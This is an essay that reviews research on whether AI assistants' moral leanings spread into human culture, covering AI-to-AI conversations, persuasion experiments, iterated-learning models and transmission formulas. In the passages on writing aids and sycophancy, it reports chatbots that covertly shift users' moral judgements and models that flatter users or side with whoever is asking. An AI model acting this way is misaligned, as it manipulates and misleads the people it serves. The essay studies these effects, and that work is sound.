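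The end state depended on a long, uninterrupted exchange. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they typically stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual themes appeared. Conversations with a task reached that state less often, although about 13% of Anthropic's automated safety tests still did within 50 turns.

The end point also changed within about a year as new models were released. Anthropic repeated the experiment on several generations of Claude and published the results in April 2026. The ecstatic endings occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended in exchanges of single emoji. With Claude Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end.

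*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) nevertheless found the spiritual state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as in models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it. Anthropic probably got a different result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it counted only endings full of capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quieter, meditative conversations. The two teams also used different opening instructions.

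Lopez-Sola and colleagues also measured whether the conversations changed the models' moral outlook. Six models answered a survey about human nature, truth and morality before and after a 60-message conversation between two copies of the same model. Afterward, the models were more likely to endorse moral relativism, the view that moral standards are relative rather than absolute. This happened whether or not the conversation had reached the spiritual state. The instruction that opened the conversation may explain part of the shift, but the full conversation changed more answers than the instruction alone did.

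This is the most direct evidence so far that repeated exchanges between AIs move moral views in a common direction, but it is still weak. Each model took the survey after only one conversation, and a shift in its answers lasts only while that conversation stays in its context. The shift did not make the models more permissive in practice. After talking, every model that had room to improve gave safe responses to a larger share of harmful requests, although the gain was marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also became safer after a conversation about arithmetic, so the safety gain may have little to do with moral or spiritual content.

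Debates on contested issues lead to less uniform results. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial social and policy topics for 20 turns. They compared the replies using embeddings and, after each turn, asked the models to rate their own support for the proposition from 1 to 5. When two copies of the same model talked, each model's conversations ended in their own region of the embedding space, even when neither copy was assigned a side. Without assigned sides, Grok 4.1's ratings settled in the supportive half of the scale and Claude Haiku 4.5's settled below the midpoint. The models did not simply become more extreme, so the runaway growth that Alexander proposes for warmth does not seem to apply to opinions.

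When Ko and Geiping paired different models and assigned them opposite sides, the final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model talked to itself. Some of this convergence was in style. For instance, Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Changes in opinion varied by model. Models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba tended to move towards neutrality, OpenAI's sometimes came to support a proposition they had been told to oppose, and Grok kept its strong support throughout.

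The influence was also unequal. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards the region where its partner would have ended up alone, while Nvidia's Nemotron moved 59% of the way. If moral views behave like this too, a text that passes between several companies' assistants would reflect some assistants' leanings more than others', rather than the average of them all.

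## Do people keep what an AI passes to them?

An AI's leaning reaches human culture only if people take it up, still hold it later and pass it on. Text that passes only between AIs can therefore drift a long way without affecting anyone's moral views. Suppose an assistant tells 100 people that "hurtful" is a better word than "shameful" for missing a family funeral. If 40 of them agree, 20 still think so a month later and four ever tell anyone else, the assistant has influenced many conversations but very little of what people teach one another. Researchers have tested the first step many times, the second occasionally, and the third mainly with puzzles and stories.

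### Moral views after a conversation

In the most thorough experiment on the first two steps, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o that each argued from a single moral principle. One was deontological, meaning it reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on killing an innocent person. The other was utilitarian, meaning it favoured whatever did the most good overall. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each of them discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without an AI.

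Simply counting how often people accept a harmful act can't separate the two principles, because someone might accept it out of concern for the consequences or out of indifference to rules. So in ten of the dilemmas the harmful act does more good than harm, and the principles conflict. In the other ten it does too little good to justify it, and both principles condemn it. Two scores for each person follow from this:

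U = a − c

D = c / (1 − U)

Here a is the share of harmful acts that the person rejects when the principles agree, and c is the share they reject when the principles conflict. U measures the inclination to judge by consequences, and D the inclination to judge by rules. Someone who rejects nine of ten acts when the principles agree and six of ten when they conflict has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

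Each model moved people towards its own principle. Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than people who had talked to the other model, and 0.98 lower on U. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 on D and 0.73 on U. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.90 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scored above about 82% of the other group, and a gap of 0.53 means above about 70%.

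After two weeks, 59% of one gap and 74% of the other remained. If the gaps kept shrinking at the same rates, about an eighth of the first and a little under a third of the second would be left after eight weeks, but the experiment ended too early to check this. Participants also saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers instead of reasoning in a new way.

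A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without an AI. Compared with this group, people who used the rule-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on D and 0.75 lower on U, while those who used the consequence-based model scored 0.67 higher on U. Lyu and colleagues then asked everyone about 11 new policies that their local government might introduce, although the models had not discussed politics. The researchers estimated how much each model changed support for these policies through its effect on people's moral inclinations. By raising D, the rule-based model made people less likely to vote for each of the 11, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The consequence-based model had no significant effect on support through moral inclinations.

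These policies don't all come from one side of politics. The researchers attribute the effect to omission bias, which would make voting for a new policy feel morally riskier than keeping the old one. If so, an AI's moral leaning can influence opinions on subjects the conversation never covered. But the estimates assume that a higher D causes people to oppose new policies. The researchers randomly assigned the models, not the D scores, so something else could explain why people with high scores were more opposed.

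Everyday assistants probably have a smaller effect, because they don't argue from one principle through 20 dilemmas in a row and they often agree with the user.

A chatbot with hidden instructions can also change people's moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. Each person discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below it, and the other four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

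High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only about half of the participants had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

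The chatbot may not have caused this result, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, whatever happens in between, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations averaged 5.4, which is too close to the middle to show this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

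The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts. Someone may therefore come to see an act as less wrong but still want the same penalty for it, and penalties can keep a norm in force after opinions about it have softened.

Some people change a moral judgement after reading a single argument. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave 130 people in Japan two versions of the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, pulling a switch would divert the trolley so that it killed one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it was to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Each participant gave a judgement, watched a recording of ChatGPT writing arguments for the opposite view, and then judged again. About 32% reversed their judgement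 in the switch version and 37% in the footbridge version.

Some of the people who reversed their judgement might have done so without the AI's argument. The experiment did not include a group that saw a person's argument or a group that saw none, and the researchers did not check later whether the reversals lasted. People who had found the first judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it, while their trust in AI made no detectable difference.

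ChatGPT argued against whatever each person had said, so it pushed people in opposite directions. At first, 65% approved of pulling the switch. If 32% of each side changed their minds, approval would fall to about 55%, much closer to an even split. So an AI can change many people's judgements without leading them all to the same moral view.

People may also return to their first opinion after hearing other views. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, found that advice shifted people's choices for a time, but they often moved back towards their initial preferences after receiving other input. Robots influenced people about as much as human advisers did. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiment probably heard few arguments about trolleys and lifeboats in the two weeks after their conversations, whereas Teresa's relatives would certainly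 tell her what they thought of Marco.

### Assistants with no instructions to persuade

The best evidence on ordinary assistants concerns policy, not morals. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Most discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxation, voting and how chatbots should behave. The rest, a comparison group, talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

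About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions of American politics and 1.30 points on questions about AI. Those averages count movement in either direction, so they include the random variation that appears whenever people answer a question twice. The models' average influence was modest compared with that of models instructed to persuade in earlier studies.

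Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss proposals in small groups. Average opinion on the 65 proposals tended to shift in the same direction after an AI conversation as after a poll. The conversations about travel did not show this pattern. So the models had some common influence on people's opinions, which may have come from the kind of information that citizens also get from a good discussion.

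However, the AI conversations did not bring people's views closer together. The polls had reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points higher than before, though this did not differ significantly from the change in the comparison group. The gap between the parties stayed about the same.

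The researchers found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects on opinion. This counts against the idea that competition between assistants will preserve variety. But they measured opinions only right after the conversation, and people may hold moral convictions more firmly than views on ranked-choice voting.

An AI can influence people without a conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results about disputed issues, with or without an AI summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support that were closer to its position. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Marco might adopt a view of his mother's complaint from the summary on his phone, without ever asking an assistant for its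 opinion.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Teresa's position is different because she is the one writing. If she accepts a sentence saying that Marco's absence hurt her, she may start to think of it that way. Several experiments have tested whether an assistant can change a writer's opinion by suggesting words.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early study by Maurice Jakesch. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions were biased towards one answer. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

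A 2026 study led by Cornell University researchers extended this to other contested issues. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, participants answered survey questions on subjects such as the death penalty, and some saw autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. The attitudes of those who saw the suggestions shifted towards that side, even if they used none of the suggested text. Most participants did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed.

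So an assistant's influence can't be judged from the words a person accepts. Even if Teresa rejects the softer sentence and sends her original accusation, she has read another account of what Marco did wrong.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this influence works by interviewing 19 people while showing them replays of their writing sessions, and by analysing the records of 1,291 sessions. The assistant, again biased for or against social media, offered text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Writers often began to judge its suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to say. They then developed the suggested idea in their own words, and felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

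A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. The assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so some writers may have covered those topics anyway. But the interviews support the view that many of the ideas came from the suggestions.

Warnings don't seem to protect writers. In the Cornell study, the AI's suggestions shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers told them, before or after the task, that the AI was biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning did make people harder to persuade when they then talked to a model that was trying to change their political views. Warnings may work better in conversations because a wary person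 can resist a chatbot's arguments, whereas a suggested phrase influences which thoughts come to mind. Nobody has tested the two kinds of influence side by side.

In all these writing experiments, researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong bias. Ordinary assistants mostly have weaker leanings, which probably affect any single text less, though people may encounter them every day.

### From one person to the next

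An idea that someone has held for two weeks must still be passed on to others before it becomes part of a culture. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people pass on what they learn from a machine by placing an algorithm in chains of human players. The players had to find a path of eight moves through a small network. Each move won or lost points, and the best path sometimes began with a large loss. People tend to avoid such paths, so the researchers designed the algorithm to explore them.

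The researchers ran 1,600 chains of eight players, and in half of them the algorithm took the second position. Each player watched a 15-second animation of the previous player's moves, saw the score and then had 15 seconds to enter a path. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were watching a person or a machine.

On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the player right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players in that position would have scored without the algorithm. The next player's advantage was about 13 points, but the evidence for it was weak. Later players had gone back to avoiding losses and had no advantage.

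People copied good solutions more than bad ones, but they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person whose solution scored equally well. They also copied less from human players who had accepted large losses. Since they didn't know which players were machines, they must have been reacting to the moves themselves.

*Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (Thompson and Griffiths, 2021) offers a mathematical account of why better solutions can disappear like this. Participants designed arrowheads for a virtual hunt by adjusting the length and the width of the base. Each saw the previous person's design for three seconds, redrew it from memory, tested four variations and passed on a final design. The researchers varied which shape scored best. In separate chains, 250 people only redrew what they had seen, without scores, and their designs showed which shape people tended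 towards on their own.

Where the best shape was close to this favoured one, participants scored an average of 950 points out of 1,000. Where it was furthest away, they scored 856. Scores stopped improving after about the third person, so longer chains would probably not have closed the gap. The model behind the experiment predicts where a chain settles:

end point = m + β(b − m)

β = k / (k + λ)

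The favoured design is m and the best design is b. When people reconstruct a design from memory, they move it a fraction λ of the way towards m. When they test variations and see the scores, they move it a fraction k of the way towards b. The design settles between the two, closer to the one with the stronger pull. In the experiment, the chains ended about a third of the way from m to b, a fraction written as β. By this formula, the pull of habit towards m was about twice as strong as the pull of the scores towards b.

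If nobody can see a score, k is zero and the chain returns to m, as in the idealised chains that Griffiths and Kalish studied. It returns faster when λ is large, either because people see or remember the previous version poorly or because they have firm expectations. A moral argument that someone half remembers from a chat and retells to relatives with settled opinions would revert quickly for both reasons.

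### When a machine's discovery lasts

A later experiment had a different outcome. For *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues recruited 1,155 people to play a similar network game. The best strategy was to accept several small losses early on, because these led to a part of the network where every move could win 400 points. The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the strategy by practising the game.

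In populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In all 15 populations with machines, people in the second generation learned it, and in nine of them somebody was still using it in the last generation. In each later generation of the populations with machines, between 30 and 50% of people could describe the strategy in writing, so they weren't just copying moves.

Even here the benefit shrank. In the generation that learned directly from the machines, people scored about 405 points more than people in populations without machines. Three generations later, the difference was 229 points.

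In the 2022 experiment, each player saw one path once and could not choose whom to learn from. In the 2025 experiment, players saw the average scores of five people or machines from the previous generation and chose one as a teacher. They watched four of the teacher's solutions, repeated them and got feedback on their own attempts. In the generation after the machines, 90% of players chose a machine.

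Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can change human culture if people are unlikely to find it by themselves, can learn it and teach it, and can see that it works. In a computer simulation of the experiment, machines had no lasting effect on a difficult strategy when learners picked their teachers at random instead of by score.

### Which case do moral ideas resemble?

Moral ideas can easily meet the second of these conditions. Marco's sister needs only a minute to learn what "setting boundaries" means, and she can explain it to her family over dinner. The third is harder to meet, because nobody can look up the average score of a view about what sons owe their mothers. People who disagree about the view will often also disagree about what counts as success. Teresa might want a public apology, while Marco might be content if everyone stopped talking about the funeral.

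Still, moral ideas have effects that people notice. If Teresa sends the assistant's gentler letter and Marco phones that evening, she may write the same way next time and recommend it to her sister. She can't know whether her own draft would have worked just as well, but Singh's account of healing rituals suggests that people keep practices that only seem to work. People would therefore tend to keep wording that eases conflict, whether or not it accurately describes the wrong that was done.

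Approval is another visible reward. People in the vignette experiments may have taken more care over stories of good deeds because they wanted to make a good impression. If an assistant's moral vocabulary makes a speaker sound fair and thoughtful, people may repeat it for the same reason. They would have a reason to drop it among listeners who find it cold or foreign.

The first condition, that people are unlikely to find the idea by themselves, matters less for morals than for puzzles. Language models learn about morality from text that people wrote, so most of the moral ideas they suggest already have human supporters. An assistant's moral leanings differ from its users' mainly in emphasis, such as how much weight each gives to loyalty.

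If the results from games carry over, people should tend to keep an assistant's changes that fit their own leanings and undo those that don't. A family that already cares a good deal about hurt feelings would keep the softer account of Marco's absence, while one that cares more about loyalty would soon go back to talking about duty. The same assistant might then have a lasting effect on how people talk about morality in one society and almost none in another.

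People might keep more than this suggests, for two reasons. First, in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the conversations still affected how people judged dilemmas two weeks later. In the arrowhead model, this means the AI had moved m, the point that people's own reconstructions lean towards, at least for those people and for a time. An idea would then last longer among people who had all used the same assistant than among people who had only heard the idea from someone else.

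Second, assistants appear repeatedly. The algorithm in the 2022 experiment took a single turn, but when Brinkmann and colleagues simulated chains with algorithms mixed in throughout, the improvement could last. How much of a chain an AI must occupy to have a lasting effect is a separate mathematical question.

Whether people know an idea came from an AI may also matter. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications when they believed a human had written them, whoever the real author was. Marco might therefore discount a view he knows came from an assistant. But when his sister repeats the idea at dinner, her family takes it for her own opinion. An AI's moral idea could become more persuasive after a person passes it on.

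### Stories in mixed chains

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows moral content through a chain of people and AIs. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read and judge the final text from chains of AI agents, but they don't pass anything on. The experiments in which people and AIs take turns have used creative writing.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) started with a short story about a man called John, who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a participant at every point of a five-by-five grid chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Some grids contained only people, some only copies of GPT-4o, and some an equal mixture. A new person took each human turn, so 879 people took part.

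Stories in the human grids still included John, the cat and the keys at the end, while those in the AI grids lost them and turned to dreams, dancing and the cosmos. People in the mixed grids wrote stories between these extremes, so they took up some of the AI's themes and passed them on. Stories in the mixed grids also became more varied over time and ended up more varied than those in the AI grids.

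So people pass on some of what they get from an AI when they have no score to guide them. But GPT-4o filled half the positions in every round, so we can't tell from the experiment whether its themes would have survived without it. People were also told to elaborate creatively, which gave them a reason to accept new material without worrying about accuracy. Someone retelling a family quarrel, by contrast, usually wants to get the facts right.

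AIs were more conservative when the work was divided differently. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran chains in which one participant planned a story, the next wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. AIs tended to keep what they received and add detail, while people more often removed or transformed parts of it. When one person planned the story and AIs did everything else, the finished stories were still more varied than those from all-AI chains.

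So whether people or AIs preserve more of the original depends on the task. GPT-4o lost John and his key when it had few constraints, whereas the AIs in the second experiment worked from a plan or review comments. This fits Perez and colleagues' finding that chains of AIs keep less of a text when the task is freer.

A direct test would pass an accusation like Teresa's along two sets of chains, one with only people and one with an assistant at some links. Readers would rate how much blame each version conveyed and whether it described the wrong as disloyalty or as hurt. Several people would have to follow the last assistant in a chain, because only those later links can show whether people keep the changes or undo them.

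## How far could AI move an attractor shared by people?

An AI assistant can strongly shift every text it handles and still have little lasting effect if people retell the content many times between the times the AI handles it. The lasting effect depends on how often the AI handles the content and how strongly it shifts the content compared with how strongly people do.

Suppose readers rate each account of Marco's absence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the account places the wrong entirely in the hurt he caused and 1 means it places the wrong entirely in his neglect of family duty. When people in Teresa's village retell the story, they tend to shift it towards 0.8, while the assistant shifts it towards 0.3. These numbers and the others in the calculation are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for moral content.

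### People and an AI in one chain

Call the people's attractor h and the AI's a. A human retelling covers a fraction p of the distance to h, and an AI retelling covers a fraction q of the distance to a. The AI produces a share m of the retellings, scattered at random among the human ones. If an account is now at x, the next retelling changes it on average by:

(1 − m)p(h − x) + mq(a − x)

The account settles where the two terms cancel:

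x = [(1 − m)ph + mqa] / [(1 − m)p + mq]

Suppose that p is 0.1 and that the AI produces a fifth of the retellings. If its pull is also 0.1, the account settles at 0.70. If its pull is 0.4, the account settles at 0.55, halfway between the two attractors. If its pull is 0, the account stays at 0.8 however often people use the assistant, so a faithful channel moves nothing. Other combinations give these end points:

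| AI's share of retellings | AI pull of 2% | AI pull of 10% | AI pull of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Let w be the fraction of the distance from h to a that the account ends up covering. The formula then becomes:

w / (1 − w) = [m / (1 − m)] × [q / p]

For a given share of retellings, how far the account moves depends only on the ratio of the AI's pull to people's. An AI that pulls four times as hard as people must produce a fifth of the retellings to move the account halfway. It must produce half of them if its pull equals people's, and four fifths if its pull is a quarter of theirs. At a share of 0.5%, the rough estimate for ChatGPT's share of moral talk, even a pull of 40% would move the account only from 0.80 to 0.79. Any large effect would therefore have to come from kinds of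 communication in which assistants are much more common, such as difficult letters.

The end point is an average across accounts from the assistant and from people. With a share of 20% and a pull of 40%, accounts that come straight from the assistant average 0.45, while those from a person average about 0.58. People's own leaning hasn't changed, so if they stopped using the assistant, each retelling would close a tenth of the gap to 0.8, and after seven retellings the account would be back at 0.68. This is why the single algorithm in the 2022 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues had no lasting effect.

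An assistant's pull varies with the task, as it did in the chains that Perez and colleagues ran. Some turns also matter more than others, though the formula treats them all as equal. In the writing chains of Li and colleagues, having a person plan the story increased the variety of the finished stories much more than having a person write or review it. An idea that sets the direction of a text may survive many later edits.

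Tsirtsis and colleagues reach a similar formula for a social network. In their mathematical model, people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they perceive in their neighbours' posts, and an AI alters every post on the way. The AI acts like an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. Suppose everyone starts at h and gives weight s to that original opinion, while the AI moves each post a fraction r of the way to a. Opinion then settles at:

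x = [sh + (1 − s)ra] / [s + (1 − s)r]

If s and r are both 0.1, a single edit moves a post from 0.80 to 0.75, but opinion eventually settles at 0.56. The final shift is almost five times as large as the shift from one edit, because people who read altered posts write new posts that the AI alters again. The amount of amplification depends on how stubborn people are. If they give half the weight to their original opinion, the final shift is slightly smaller than the shift from one edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found amplification in simulations on real network data.

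### Two groups, and a wider spread

Suppose two groups, with attractors at 0.2 and 0.8, share an assistant whose attractor is at 0.5. With the same 20% share and 40% pull, the groups settle at 0.35 and 0.65, so the distance between them falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

The assistant halves the gap between the groups wherever its attractor is, because both groups' accounts move halfway to it. If its attractor were at 0.9, the groups would settle at 0.55 and 0.85, which are also 0.3 apart. An assistant that adapted to each group's attractor would leave the gap as it was.

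Weakening works differently. An attractor is weak if versions are scattered widely around it, and scatter grows when errors enter faster than people correct them. Suppose every retelling adds a random error with variance v, and the assistant has no pull of its own. Human retellings still shrink each account's distance from h, but AI retellings leave it as it is. The variance of the accounts then settles at:

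v / [(1 − m)(1 − (1 − p)²)]

When p is 0.1, the variance is about 5.3v if only people retell the story and about 26v if the AI produces 80% of the retellings. The typical distance from the attractor, measured by the standard deviation, slightly more than doubles. The average account stays at 0.8.

This result holds only if the assistant makes random errors, like a translation tool that is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too mild. If the assistant copied accounts perfectly, the variance would stay at 5.3v, because people would still correct every error that entered. An assistant with the same attractor as people would reduce the variance, to about 3.6v with a 20% share and a 40% pull towards 0.8.

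### Chains of learners with the same expectations

The formula leaves open why anyone's retellings should lean towards a particular point. Research on iterated learning offers an explanation. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, defines it as a process in which people acquire knowledge or behaviour by observing others who acquired it in the same way. The mathematical work usually assumes that learners follow Bayes' rule:

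P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, not a position on the scale, and d is what the learner observes. P(h), the prior, is how likely h seemed to the learner before observing d. P(d | h) is how likely d would be if h were true. Their product, adjusted so that the probabilities of all hypotheses add up to one, gives the learner's new belief.

For example, learners might study a made-up language in which some sentences follow a grammatical rule and others break it. Each learner sees ten sentences and writes ten for the next. A common way to describe a learner's prior is to treat it as a few sentences she has already seen. Suppose she starts with three, two of which follow the rule. If five of the ten real sentences follow it, that makes seven out of thirteen, and on average about 54% of the sentences she writes will follow the rule.

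Her prior has pulled the language 23% of the way from 50% to 67%, the share she expected, because three of her thirteen sentences are imaginary. If everyone in the chain has the same prior, the pull repeats at every step and the average settles at 67%, whatever the first learner saw. Showing each learner more sentences weakens the pull and slows the process but doesn't change the end point.

This is an instance of the result that Griffiths and Kalish proved for like-minded learners.

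Researchers have used iterated learning to study an AI's expectations too. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), GPT-4 repeatedly estimated how long a man would live, given his current age, in 100 chains with random starting points. GPT-4 was not retrained between steps, so the answers the chains converged on should reflect the expectations it already had. A similar experiment with accounts of wrongdoing could estimate a, the AI's moral attractor.

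Even like-minded learners don't always reproduce their shared prior. If they always choose the likeliest hypothesis, they exaggerate it.

### When the learners differ

A chain that includes both people and an AI breaks the assumption of a shared prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) simulated chains of learners with different priors. Half the learners had the weak prior just described, and half had a strong prior against the rule, equivalent to having seen eleven sentences of which only one followed it. Chains made up only of learners with the strong prior settled at 9%.

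The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two priors. The formula for people and an AI also gives 27%. The strong learners' pull is 11/21, or 52%, against 23% for the weak learners, so the end point is closer to the strong learners' prior. The weak learners also changed their behaviour more, following the rule in 36% of their sentences instead of 67%, while the strong learners' rate rose only from 9% to 17.5%.

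A small minority with a strong preference can shift what a whole population converges on. In a 2018 paper, Navarro and colleagues simulated a population in which 95% of learners had no preference and 5% strongly favoured one rule. The population followed that rule almost 80% of the time. When learners always chose the most likely hypothesis, nearly everyone eventually adopted the rule.

Their jury example shows the difference between having a strong opinion and ignoring other people's. Twelve jurors vote by passing along a notepad, but each can read the imprint of the previous vote. Some jurors think there is a 60% chance that the evidence favours the plaintiff and treat the previous vote as 90% reliable. Such a juror's confidence in the plaintiff's case rises to 93% if the previous juror voted for the plaintiff and falls to 14% if that juror voted for the defendant.

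A juror like this votes for the plaintiff 14% of the time after a vote for the defendant, and for the defendant 7% of the time after a vote for the plaintiff. Switches towards the plaintiff are about twice as likely, so a jury of these jurors settles at 67% for the plaintiff, not 60%. The jurors exaggerate their shared opinion because they treat the previous vote as new evidence, although everyone heard the same trial.

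Other jurors ignore the notepad and vote for the plaintiff 40% of the time. When Navarro and colleagues mixed the two kinds equally, the vote settled at 43%, much closer to the unresponsive jurors' 40% than to the others' 67%. The exact figure depends on how reliable the responsive jurors think the previous vote is, and rises to 45% if they think it is 90% reliable. The unresponsive jurors dominated because their pull was 1, meaning that they replaced any vote they received with their own. Their opinion was no more extreme than that of the others.

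An experiment with people supports this. Before Australia's 2016 election, 196 Americans and 124 Australians read a tipsy friend's advice about who would become prime minister, then made their own prediction. About 60% of the Americans followed the advice, while the Australians mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend said. Navarro and colleagues then simulated chains from these answers. Turnbull was the most common answer even when only 10 to 20% of the people in a chain were Australian.

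The Americans had good reason to defer, since the Australians knew more about the subject. Unresponsive members can improve a chain as well as distort it. They also don't always shift the average. In another simulation, where learners' opinions varied continuously, the average moved only when the most extreme learners were also the most confident and faced no equally confident opponents. Assistants with opposite leanings could balance each other, but those researchers have tested mostly lean in similar directions.

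### Is an assistant an unresponsive juror?

A deployed assistant mostly stays the same between conversations, because the underlying AI model doesn't learn from each exchange. If Teresa persuades it that Marco's duty matters more than his feelings, her neighbour will usually still get answers with the original leaning. People, however, carry what they hear from one conversation into the next. So until the developer releases an update, an assistant influences its users as a whole much more than they influence it.

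An assistant's moral views can shift within a conversation. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) measured how far eight models moved when they read an argument against their own view. The models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. When the argument defended a position one or two points from their own, they typically moved 30 to 50% of the way toward it. When the position was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24% of the way.

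If a model moves 40% of the way toward a user's view, its answer is still 60% of the way from that view to the model's own. When the user's view is distant from the model's, the answer is 76 to 93% of the way to the model's own view. These are strong pulls, and they are strongest on the users who disagree most. DeepSeek's model was an exception because it moved more toward distant positions than toward some near ones.

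Group pressure had a similarly limited effect on the more capable models. Wang and Koch had a model discuss a dilemma with three copies of itself, each assigned a position. When all three copies opposed the model's initial position, the five more capable models abandoned it in about 42% of trials, and the two less capable ones in about 92%. The more capable models tended to keep their position if even one copy agreed with them.

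The design probably made the models less likely to change their answers than they are in daily use, because Wang and Koch reminded each model of its earlier answer before presenting the opposing argument. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models become more confident in an answer after choosing it, but also give too much weight to advice that contradicts it. Someone who asks an assistant about a family quarrel usually speaks first, so the assistant has no earlier answer to keep to.

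Flattery further reduces an assistant's influence on the shared attractor. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models shifted towards agreement or taking no position when they gave verdicts directly to users, compared with their independent judgements of the same behaviour and opinions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) discusses a more extreme case, in which a model tells both parties to the same conflict that they are in the right. Such an assistant repeats the view of whoever is using it, so other people determine where moral ideas converge.

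Even so, flattery could change the chain indirectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) concludes that people who reason well would get no closer to the truth by talking to agreeable chatbots, but would become more certain of what they already believed. Greater certainty would probably make people pull harder towards their own attractor. If that pull, p, rose from 0.1 to 0.2, an assistant with a 20% share and a 40% pull would move the account only to 0.63 instead of 0.55. A flattering assistant might therefore protect existing attractors from other influences and keep groups apart.

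An assistant thus most resembles the unresponsive juror when it edits, summarises or translates without knowing what its user thinks. It resembles the juror least when it advises someone who has just stated an opinion, so the two cases require different values of q.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Measuring how far one moral theme has moved is a poor guide to how far others have moved. An assistant might replace disloyalty with poor communication in Teresa's letter but leave the amount of blame unchanged, and a scale for blame would miss the change. Navarro and colleagues simulated learners who sorted eight items into two categories. Mixing different learners in a chain barely changed the average tendency to group similar items together, but it almost eliminated differences in how evenly learners divided the items.

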